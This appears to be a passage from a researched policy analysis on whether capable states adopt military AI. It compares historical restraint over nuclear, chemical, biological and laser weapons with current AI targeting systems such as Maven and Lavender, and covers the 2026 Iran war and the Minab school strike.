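The forecast is very different for AI that requires a force to reorganise. Software that coordinated a whole battle, or large swarms of cheap drones, would need new specialists, new training and new routes to promotion. It might also reduce the importance of the crewed aircraft and ships on which senior officers have built their careers. Adoption capacity theory implies that many capable states will test such systems, and perhaps field some, without reorganising their forces around them. The leading power could be among the slowest to adopt them, as Britain was with carriers. The US Navy has already chosen to fund a refuelling drone instead of a stealthy armed one. A state that did reorganise would probably keep its advantage for years.

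Adoption would then depend on selection instead of emulation, and selection works only when a war or a serious loss of influence exposes the states that lag behind. Ding and Dafoe roughly estimate that if AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the advances of the early 2010s, its slow early period could last until around the 2050s. They mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner, so the wait could be shorter. Faster progress in AI itself would shorten it only in part, since much of the delay with electricity came from training people and reorganising work.

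States will also find it hard to tell how far their rivals have got with military AI. An American MQ-9 Reaper drone flown by a remote pilot would look the same from outside as one flown by software. Horowitz expects governments to assume the worst about progress they can't see. They may then hurry to match abilities that no rival has, as happened in part with the giant Soviet bomb.

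## Capable states that held back

Adoption capacity explains why states that want a weapon may fail to get it, but not why states that could have a weapon decide against it. If such states are common, capability is not enough to predict that a state will adopt military AI. Nuclear weapons are the best case to check, because no weapon is more powerful and scholars have counted both the states that could build them and the states that did.

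### How many capable states built the bomb

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that splits most easily, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Getting this material is usually the hardest part of building a bomb, so researchers often treat a state with either kind of plant as having nuclear latency, the capacity to build nuclear weapons. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted 31 such states between 1939 and 2012, ten of which went on to acquire weapons. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, leaving nine with weapons today.

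*When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) also arrives at 31 states, but by counting those that at least explored a weapons programme rather than those with the capacity for one. *Paths Untaken*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (Verfassungsblog, 2022), gives a range of about 31 to 38 programmes undertaken or considered.

| Group of states | Number | Share that acquired nuclear weapons |
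|---|---|---|
| Had enrichment or reprocessing capacity, 1939–2012 | 31 | 32% |
| At least explored a weapons programme | 31 | 32% |
| Launched a weapons programme | 17 | 59% |
| All members of the United Nations today | 193 | 5% |

The 5% figure is almost useless here, since most members of the United Nations could not build a bomb. The 32% for states with the capacity is much more relevant to the claim, but it mixes several kinds of state. Some, such as Pakistan, built their plants to make bombs, so the decision came before the capacity. Others wanted fuel for power stations. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that countries are now considering their own enrichment plants because Russia has over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity. A state that enriches uranium for electricity and never considers a bomb has not held back from building one.

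The count also includes laboratory-scale work. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, notes that South Korea has worked at this scale and can't currently make enough material for one bomb. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, quotes a looser, higher estimate from Greenpeace that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months.

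The 59% for states that launched a programme is the figure most favourable to the claim. Seven of these 17 states never acquired the bomb, although they had wanted it enough to start work on it. But some of the seven may have failed or stopped under pressure rather than freely choosing to go without it.

These shares count every state equally, whether it is Switzerland or China. The nine nuclear-armed states have nearly half of the world's people and include the three states that spend the most on their armed forces. The record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that every capable state adopts a powerful weapon, but much weaker evidence against the claim that most great powers do. Germany and Japan are the main exceptions among the great powers, and both have relied on American protection.

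Officials who based forecasts on states' capacity to build nuclear weapons have tended to expect more nuclear states than appeared. Knox and Squassoni (2021) describe a 1963 memo in which the US Defense Department predicted eight more, for a total of twelve. That was fairly close, since ten states have ever had nuclear weapons. After India's test in 1974, the CIA thought ten other nations had both the potential and the incentive to build them, according to an article in Bunk, an American history magazine. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since.

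### Sweden and South Africa

Sweden feared the Soviet Union, belonged to no alliance and had good scientists, uranium and an aircraft industry. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how close it came to building nuclear weapons. A few weeks after Hiroshima, the Swedish military asked the national defence research agency to study the new weapon. The agency's first report, in 1948, was optimistic, and the agency later planned for 100 tactical nuclear weapons, for use against armed forces in battle. A state-controlled company designed its civilian reactors to run on natural uranium and produce plutonium, so that Sweden could make bombs without depending on American fuel.

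In 1954 Sweden's commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons to help stop an invasion. Prime Minister Tage Erlander was initially in favour, but his Social Democratic Party was split, and its women's federation under Inga Thorsson campaigned against the bomb. Erlander persuaded the party to postpone the decision. In 1958 parliament funded research on protection against nuclear attack, which in practice also covered weapons design. The delay kept the option open but gave opponents time to organise. In 1957, 40% of Swedes supported a bomb and 36% opposed it. By 1965 only 17% supported it and 69% were against.

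Sweden's armed forces had also lost their enthusiasm for nuclear weapons. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the money, while the air force worried that paying for bombs would mean losing a new fighter aircraft. The United States offered cheap enriched uranium on condition that Sweden did not use it for weapons, which made the plutonium-producing reactors look expensive. Sweden also came to depend on American missile technology. When it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in August 1968, it still had no reprocessing plant or secure supply of heavy water, but it had most of what it needed to make a bomb.

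Sources disagree about whether the United States told Sweden it would protect it. According to *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026), an analysis from the Warsaw research institute OSW, Sweden secretly received American security assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear ones. Jonter found a 1960 American policy document that envisaged helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, but no evidence that the United States ever told Sweden about it. He thinks Swedish commanders inferred that they had American protection. On either account, the commanders believed they had some protection, and that belief made it easier for Sweden to give up the bomb.

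By 1965, cost, public opinion, American pressure and rivalry between the services all worked against the bomb, so it is hard to tell which was decisive. Jonter gives much of the credit to Erlander's patience. The Soviet threat remained, so a forecast based only on fear and capability would have been wrong.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. Its government had feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, and that fear eased when Cuban troops began leaving Angola in 1989. The white minority government was also preparing to negotiate away its monopoly on power and may not have wanted to leave nuclear weapons to its successors.

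### Stopping just short

A state that gives up the bomb can still keep some of its benefits. Fuhrmann describes a strategy of latent deterrence, in which a state acquires the technology for a bomb and uses the possibility of building one as leverage. In 1973 Spain, hoping for more US protection, showed Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, a study suggesting that it could make a bomb quickly. Joe Biden, as vice president, told Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if China did not help restrain North Korea.

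MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* explains the political scientist Vipin Narang's term "hedgers" for capable states that have held back. Germany and Japan hedge against the loss of American protection, whereas Sweden and Switzerland had weaker ties to the United States and still decided against a bomb. A hedger has not built the weapon but has gone a long way towards adopting the technology, so whether it supports or weakens the claim depends on what level of adoption the claim means.

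Latency can also provoke the attack it is meant to deter. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that states with latency are less likely to become targets in military disputes, but the United States and Israel bombed Iran despite its large enrichment plants. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026), Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities on 12 November 2026 to study leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran remains a member and officially says it does not want nuclear weapons.

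Other states may also reconsider. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports a survey suggesting that if either country decided to build a bomb, support in the other could rise rapidly. Sweden joined NATO in 2024. In a January 2026 poll cited by OSW, 68% of Swedish respondents opposed a national bomb and 17% supported one, but the defence minister has said that Sweden should allow nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime. CSIS's *Nordic Nukes* links the new nuclear debate to American threats to annex Greenland, which made the United States seem less dependable as a protector.

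### Poison gas in the Second World War

The main powers of the Second World War had large stocks of poison gas. They had used gas heavily in the First World War, when it killed about 90,000 people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use in war but not its possession, and several states reserved the right to use it if they were attacked with it. Germany also produced about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have.

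These powers nevertheless hardly used gas against one another. Britain had planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed in 1940. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military staff to consider gas attacks on German cities, and they advised against them. The United States shipped mustard gas to Europe in case Germany used gas first. When German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari in December 1943, they hit a ship carrying some of this gas, which killed over 80 servicemen.

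*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that gas would have been useful because even the threat of it makes soldiers wear masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot accurately. But gas was less useful to an army that wanted to cross the contaminated ground, and the German army relied on horses, which were hard to protect.

Fear of retaliation is the best explanation for most of the restraint. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol, and Japan used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Otto Ambros, a chemist in Germany's chemical weapons programme, told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. He was wrong, but his mistake may have helped to prevent Germany from using its nerve agent tabun in battle. Moral revulsion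 cannot explain the German decision, because the same government murdered millions of people with gas in its extermination camps.

CNAS similarly concludes that, in war generally, soldiers in combat hold back because they fear reprisal and care much less about international disapproval. This restraint depends on both sides having the weapon, so it limited use but gave each side a reason to keep its stocks. Most states renounced chemical weapons altogether only after the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Iraq in the 1980s and Syria during its civil war still used chemical weapons, mostly against people who could not retaliate in kind.

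### Biological weapons after 1969

The United States began making biological weapons during the Second World War and tested them extensively. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them and ordered the destruction of the stocks. His advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable, and thought that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack. They also worried that American research, even if it produced effective weapons, would help poorer states acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

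The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that operated under the cover of civilian research. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

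Former participants said that many of their colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. If so, Nixon's decision did little to reassure them, because outsiders could not easily tell whether a weapons laboratory had been shut down or hidden. The Soviet case shows that a treaty may do little to restrain a capable state that distrusts its rival and expects to escape detection.

The American decision is still evidence against the idea that a state must match every weapon its rival has. The United States went without biological weapons for two decades while the Soviet Union built them, and it suffered no obvious harm. It could do without them partly because it had thousands of nuclear warheads.

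### Blinding lasers and Japanese guns

In 1995 several states could make lasers that would permanently blind soldiers. A Chinese state company was advertising one, and the United States had been developing a laser mounted on a rifle. That October, before any army had widely fielded such weapons, governments agreed on a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. CNAS points out that they can still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and have a similar effect in battle. They also kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. CNAS admits that it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed, but enough governments found the injury repugnant to agree to the ban. Because the ban is narrow, it is weak evidence that states will give up a weapon they badly want, but good evidence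 that they can prohibit one use of a technology while keeping almost all its other uses.

Maas also lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. The popular account comes from Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Historians have objected that there was no general ban. The shoguns licensed gunmakers and restricted trade, but regional lords kept firearms in their armouries, and farmers used guns to drive boar and deer from their crops. Japan also had no major war for about two centuries after 1638, so its rulers had little reason to improve their guns. Japan is therefore a poor example of a state giving up a weapon while it feared attack.

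### The causes of restraint

In a 1963 memo, American officials listed cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions and moral pressure as reasons a state might not build nuclear weapons. The same reasons appear in the other cases, along with an ally's protection and fear of retaliation. Some of these reasons are much easier to reverse than others.

| Cause | Example | What could remove it |
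|---|---|---|
| Little military use | Teller's Sundial bomb | A new target or tactic |
| An acceptable substitute | Dazzlers in place of blinding lasers | An enemy defence against the substitute |
| An ally's protection | Germany and Japan | Doubts about the ally |
| Fear of retaliation | Gas between the main powers in the Second World War | An enemy that cannot reply in kind |
| Cost | Sweden's choice between bombs and fighter aircraft | Cheaper technology |
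| Domestic politics | The split among Sweden's Social Democrats | A new government or a change in public opinion |
| A norm | The ancient prohibition of poison | Repeated use without punishment |
| A treaty | Blinding lasers | Withdrawal or secret cheating |

*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) classifies possible nuclear states by the threats they faced, their strength relative to their enemies and the protection they received from allies. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) summarises later work in which Debs and Monteiro argue that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. Capability supplies much of the opportunity but not the willingness. A strong enemy may also remove the opportunity by attacking before the bomb is ready.

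### Whether history undercounts restraint

Maas argues that people underestimate how often states hold back, because weapons that appeared and treaties that failed are easier to remember than weapons that were never built. Historians who do notice an abandoned project tend to assume that it could never have worked. His examples include radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust", American weather control in the Vietnam War, nuclear-powered aircraft, and the nuclear-powered cruise missile of Project Pluto. He attributes some of these cases to cost or a belief that the weapon would not work, but puts more weight on political infighting, treaty commitments or worry about the risks in others.

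The usual reply is that states mostly renounce weapons they don't need. CNAS partly agrees, noting that many successful agreements cover weapons that are not very effective. It also reviews studies of past attempts to control weapons by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Both concluded that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important influence on whether control succeeds.

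The argument that states gave up these weapons because they didn't need them is convincing for Teller's giant bomb and fairly convincing for blinding lasers. It works less well for Sweden, whose commander-in-chief thought in 1954 that the country did need nuclear weapons. Sweden later decided against them because of politics, competing purchases and a belief that the United States would help, although the Soviet Union remained dangerous. Gas also had some military value, and generals planned for its use. These weapons were unnecessary only if "need" also depends on allies, retaliation and budgets. In that case, the argument is only that states hold back when they have good enough reasons, and it can't be used to predict which weapons they will renounce.

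Maas's argument also has a gap, because secrecy can hide adoption as well as restraint. A list compiled in 1980 would probably have included the Soviet Union among the states that had renounced biological weapons, although it was secretly developing them. Routine adoption is also easily forgotten, since few people read histories of army radios or lorries. Some of Maas's cases, such as French hovertrains and a proposed Soviet computer network, have little to do with fear of attack. His list shows that restraint happens, often for reasons other than technical failure, but it cannot show how common restraint is.

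Sweden alone is enough to refute the word "every", at least where adoption means fielding or using a weapon, so the refutation doesn't depend on how often capable states hold back. But forecasting what states will do about military AI requires asking whether the same causes of restraint apply to it.

### What these weapons had and AI lacks

Maas concedes that AI lacks several features that once made restraint easier. Some abandoned technologies took many years to develop, with an uncertain result and nothing profitable to sell along the way. A single institution often controlled the whole project, so one decision could end it. Some technologies also provoked strong public aversion. Sweden's bomb programme had most of these features. It depended on one research agency and one state-controlled company, and it would have produced no weapon until the final stages. AI companies, by contrast, can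 sell each improvement to civilian customers long before an army asks for it.

Outsiders also have a reasonable chance of finding the plants a bomb programme needs. Allison and Herzog argue that commercial AI spreads differently because states are likely to have people with the right skills already. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of military drone operations. The United States could influence Sweden through the price of uranium, but no supplier has the same influence over a state that has already downloaded a model.

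The threat of retaliation is unlikely to deter states from using military AI as it deterred them from using gas. A general who fears a rival's targeting software will want his own, and will usually lose nothing by using it first. Fear of retaliation in kind might still discourage a particular use, such as machines that hunt a country's leaders, if both sides would be worse off once it began. An ally's protection may also do less to keep a state from adopting military AI, since an ally that uses AI to plan operations will probably want its partners to have compatible systems.

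Restraint over AI as a whole therefore looks very unlikely. CNAS judges that banning all military uses is probably infeasible, but that states might prohibit or regulate some of them. Dozens of states run nuclear reactors without building bombs, and states whose armies measure distances with lasers have agreed not to blind people with them. A state could likewise use AI widely and still forbid machines to decide whom to kill.

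But with AI, a state may need to do much less to move from the permitted use to the forbidden one. In 1968 Sweden still needed a reprocessing plant, a supply of heavy water and modified aircraft to have a usable bomb. A drone that finds a target and waits for a person's approval may need only a software update to attack without that approval. A government could therefore keep its promise for years and still be able to break it within hours of a war going badly.

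## How deeply the leading armed forces use AI

The United States, Israel, Ukraine, Russia and China all use AI in their armed forces, and all but China have used it in a recent war. They differ in how much they depend on it and how much they have changed their forces to suit it. The American record is the most detailed, partly because officials and contractors like to advertise their use of AI. It shows that American forces use AI heavily for one job and lightly for most others.

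### The American strategy

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" on 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda issued that day, in which the Pentagon set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", required wider access to military data and promised more computing power. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said it deployed too little AI in the past, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies. The Pentagon now plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks.

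These orders are good evidence that the Pentagon is buying and fielding AI, but how its forces use the Maven Smart System, their flagship AI platform, is a better guide to whether it can reorganise around AI.

### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to search drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the current system works. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. The system puts all such sources, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, on one map.

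Image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target and compare the distance, fuel and time to strike for each aircraft or weapon that could hit it. The same user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Officers previously did this work on eight or nine separate systems and copied information between them by hand.

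Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use it to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the system also drafts a legal justification for each strike. An officer may therefore receive both the target and the legal argument for striking it from the same software. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It has recruited other AI companies to replace Anthropic.

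Maven is a decision-support system, so a person still has to approve each strike. Pentagon policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) calls this wording deliberately loose. The wording does not specify how long an officer must spend on a target or what he must check. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that the Pentagon, in a 2024 release, credited Maven with helping the chain of command approve strikes.

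The main claims for Maven are about speed. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude then raised it to 5,000. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

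The evidence on accuracy is much less impressive. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then, but *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or less harmful.

### The war with Iran

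The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or about 325 excluding the first day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, something else must have limited the pace after the opening attack, likely the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets. In 2003, the United States and its allies dropped about 29,000 bombs and missiles on Iraq in roughly a month without Maven. A rapid bombing campaign therefore doesn't require AI, although AI may let far fewer people plan one.

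Use of the system rose sharply during the war. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that classified use grew by 89% from one month to the next. Language model use rose by 4,425% and peaked at about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day. If the rise is measured to that peak, the earlier peak was about 440 million tokens a day. CSIS infers from Palantir's claims that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, which would put the earlier peak at about 5,500 tokens per user a day, or perhaps ten short chatbot exchanges. Most users therefore probably had access to language models before the war but did not depend on them. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what the extra use produced.

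Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but brought neither strategic success nor a change in how America fights. By October the war was nearing its eighth month with "no off-ramp in sight", according to the Associated Press' *Soldiers and Gold Star families press Army leadership*. Maven may still have succeeded at its own task, which was to help find and rank targets.

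### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, though some counts are higher. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

The fullest account comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises what they said about the intelligence failure. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the school as a military facility, although satellite images showed a playground and separate entrances.

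According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials also blamed the way the military used AI, saying that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The order for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to check targets, and the administration had cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to look for such inconsistencies.

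It is less clear how the school got onto the target list. Maven recommended the site, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision, but he was not speaking from inside knowledge of the inquiry. Nobody has shown that software chose to attack the school without human approval. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

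Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places the strike in a series of American targeting mistakes. American forces hit a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, killing at least 42 people, and killed ten civilians there in 2021 after misidentifying them. Crootof is right that the military made such mistakes without Maven, and the out-of-date record at Minab was a human failure. But speed may still have mattered. Staff with ten targets to check might have looked at recent pictures of each one, but staff with a thousand had a strong reason to assume the software had caught any problem.

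### Eight barriers to deeper use

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to adopting AI in the American forces into eight kinds. His main example is autonomous drones, which he admits are among the hardest applications, so his findings apply less well to software such as Maven. He also relies partly on his own service and on interviews, which provide vivid cases but don't show how typical those cases are.

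The technical barrier to putting AI on drones is their limited room for computers and batteries. The best programs for detecting objects perform roughly 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory. Enemies also try to fool these programs. American marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

Culture affects what a force does with machines that already work. In Iraq in 2006 the Army paired Apache helicopters with drones, and the commander of the brigade involved said that mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairs permanent, but it used the Shadow, an ageing drone that couldn't fly in some weather the helicopters could handle. It also treated the drone as an extra sensor for the pilots. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army kept the programme until 2025 anyway, and Steckler's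 own squadron won an award partly for persisting with it.

The bureaucratic barrier is clearest in the Replicator Initiative, which the Pentagon launched in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Officials had tried to avoid new bureaucracy by using the services' existing budgets, but they then had to work through the services' contracts and committees.

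Political resistance comes from protesters, technology workers and Congress, which has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its old Global Hawk drones. The main industrial barrier is dependence on China, which makes many of the batteries, motors and cheaper chips in drones. One manufacturer said building drones in the United States without Chinese parts was "literally 100 times more expensive". One exception is LUCAS, an attack drone copied from an Iranian design. A firm with perhaps fifteen employees won a contract to build it in summer 2025, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

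Testing can take longer than building. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew a year after the contract, but the Navy took six more years to clear it for operations and gave it up five years later. Although testing slows adoption, Steckler wants to keep it. He argues that soldiers won't use equipment they can't trust, and criticises the Pentagon for cutting its testing office's staff by nearly 74% in 2025.

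Integration means teaching units to use a system and changing their routines to suit it. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. The last barrier is human oversight. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, so even if a machine can produce a decision in a second, an officer's approval may take much longer.

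Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to remove most, but not all, of these barriers. Political and bureaucratic obstacles would go first. Commanders would cling to familiar methods until they saw the consequences, as Ukraine's leaders did when they at first resisted small piloted drones. Testing would speed up. But factories for missing parts would still take years to build, units would still need training, and commanders would probably keep their authority over the use of force. Fear of defeat is therefore a strong reason to adopt AI, but it does little to make up for a lack of preparation. For example, the United States rushed B-29 bombers into service in the Second World War and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

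### Israel's targeting systems

Israel's forces depended on AI for targeting in Gaza before the United States used it on a similar scale in Iran. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two of their systems in +972 Magazine in 2023 and 2024. The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender proposes people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza but produced 100 a day with AI during the 2021 war.

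Six unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham how Lavender worked. It drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. The officers said the threshold for marking someone as a target was not fixed, and that commanders lowered it when they wanted more names. At its peak, Lavender's list held about 37,000 people.

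The army allowed wide use of the list after intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The true number could be higher, because a lower threshold adds less certain identifications. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant.

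The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot fully check either account, but the denial is hard to accept as it stands. The officers agreed on many details, and in a public talk in 2023 an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find militants. The army's rules may well have required an independent examination that officers in a hurry did not carry out.

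Israel has reorganised more than most states to use AI in targeting. It set up a targets directorate in 2019 to produce targets in bulk with the help of AI. But both the directorate and the AI system Lavender supported a familiar kind of bombing campaign, and Israel's ground units changed less.

### China's purchases and plans

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so analysts must judge its use of AI mostly from what it buys and writes. In its 2019 defence white paper, China predicted a move towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would help connect weapons, sensors and commanders. Its leaders want faster progress towards this by 2027.

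Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University, in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related Chinese military contracts from 2023 and 2024. More than 1,500 organisations won them, including many private firms and universities as well as the large state arms companies. The notices are strong evidence that China's military is buying AI widely but weak evidence that its units are using it, because they don't show whether the software was delivered or put into use, and the most sensitive contracts are secret.

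The Chinese armed forces also want domestic language models. Reuters found about a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. Norinco, a state arms company, showed a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself. Researchers at a university in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Neither claim comes with an independent test, and quick assessments help little if the scenarios are unrealistic.

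Chinese officers and engineers have described many of the obstacles. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed 64 articles from Chinese journals and found repeated worries about poor data, weak networks and sensors, inadequate testing, and commanders who might trust AI too much or too little. American export controls limit access to the best chips. The Chinese military has also long complained that some of its commanders cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, and recent purges have removed many senior generals. But Steckler notes that China, unlike the United States, has the industrial base to make cheap drones. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in enemy algorithms, which suggests that it takes American military AI seriously.

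### Five users compared

The table gives the highest grade of adoption supported by reasonable evidence. "Claimed" marks entries that rest mainly on statements by governments or companies.

| | Targeting and planning software | AI in drones and other weapons | Reorganising the force around AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Used in combat. The size of the benefit is claimed. | Fielded in small numbers, with pilots closely involved | A stated aim, with early results in one corps's exercises |
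| Israel | Used in combat. The army disputes how. | Fielded, mostly for narrow tasks such as air defence | Partial, in the production of targets |
| China | Bought and tested. Regular use is claimed. | Tested and displayed. Performance is claimed. | Stated doctrine |
| Ukraine | Used in combat | Used in combat, mainly to help pilots reach targets. Some success rates are claimed. | Partial. A separate drone service exists, built mostly around human pilots. |
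| Russia | Little reliable public evidence | Used in combat. Full autonomy is claimed. | A new drone branch, also built mostly around pilots |

This pattern supports the claim that every capable state will adopt military AI, if adoption means buying it, issuing it to units and using it when at war. The support is limited because these five states are leading users and four of them have been at war, so their behavior doesn't show what Brazil or Switzerland will do. China's lack of a combat record doesn't count against the claim, because it has had no war in which to use its AI.

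The evidence weakens the stronger forecast that armed forces will soon remake themselves around AI. The US military has more money than any rival, explicit orders from its leaders and a war to fight, yet its new career path for AI officers will probably produce too few of them, and its new robotics technicians won't serve below brigade level. Adoption capacity theory and the history of electricity both give reason to expect this kind of delay, so the present pattern cannot show whether reorganisation will come late or not at all.

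AI can affect who dies even if a force has not reorganised. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become a normal part of military work, people may give up careful consideration for speed. Central Command added Maven to its existing chain of command and databases, and some staff came to expect the software to do checks that nobody had assigned to it.

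## How military AI reaches other states and armed groups

Most states cannot develop military AI on the scale of the United States or China, but they can buy it from a foreign company, adapt a published model, learn from a partner at war, or build some of it at home. States used all four routes in 2025 and 2026, and each left them dependent on others for something important.

### Buying a finished system

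On 25 March 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven, Palantir's targeting and planning software, for the headquarters that run its operations (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). By August the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO's largest exercises, was training selected staff to use it. The defence publisher Janes quotes a vice admiral as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." An alliance can therefore install such a system within months but take much longer to learn what it is good for.

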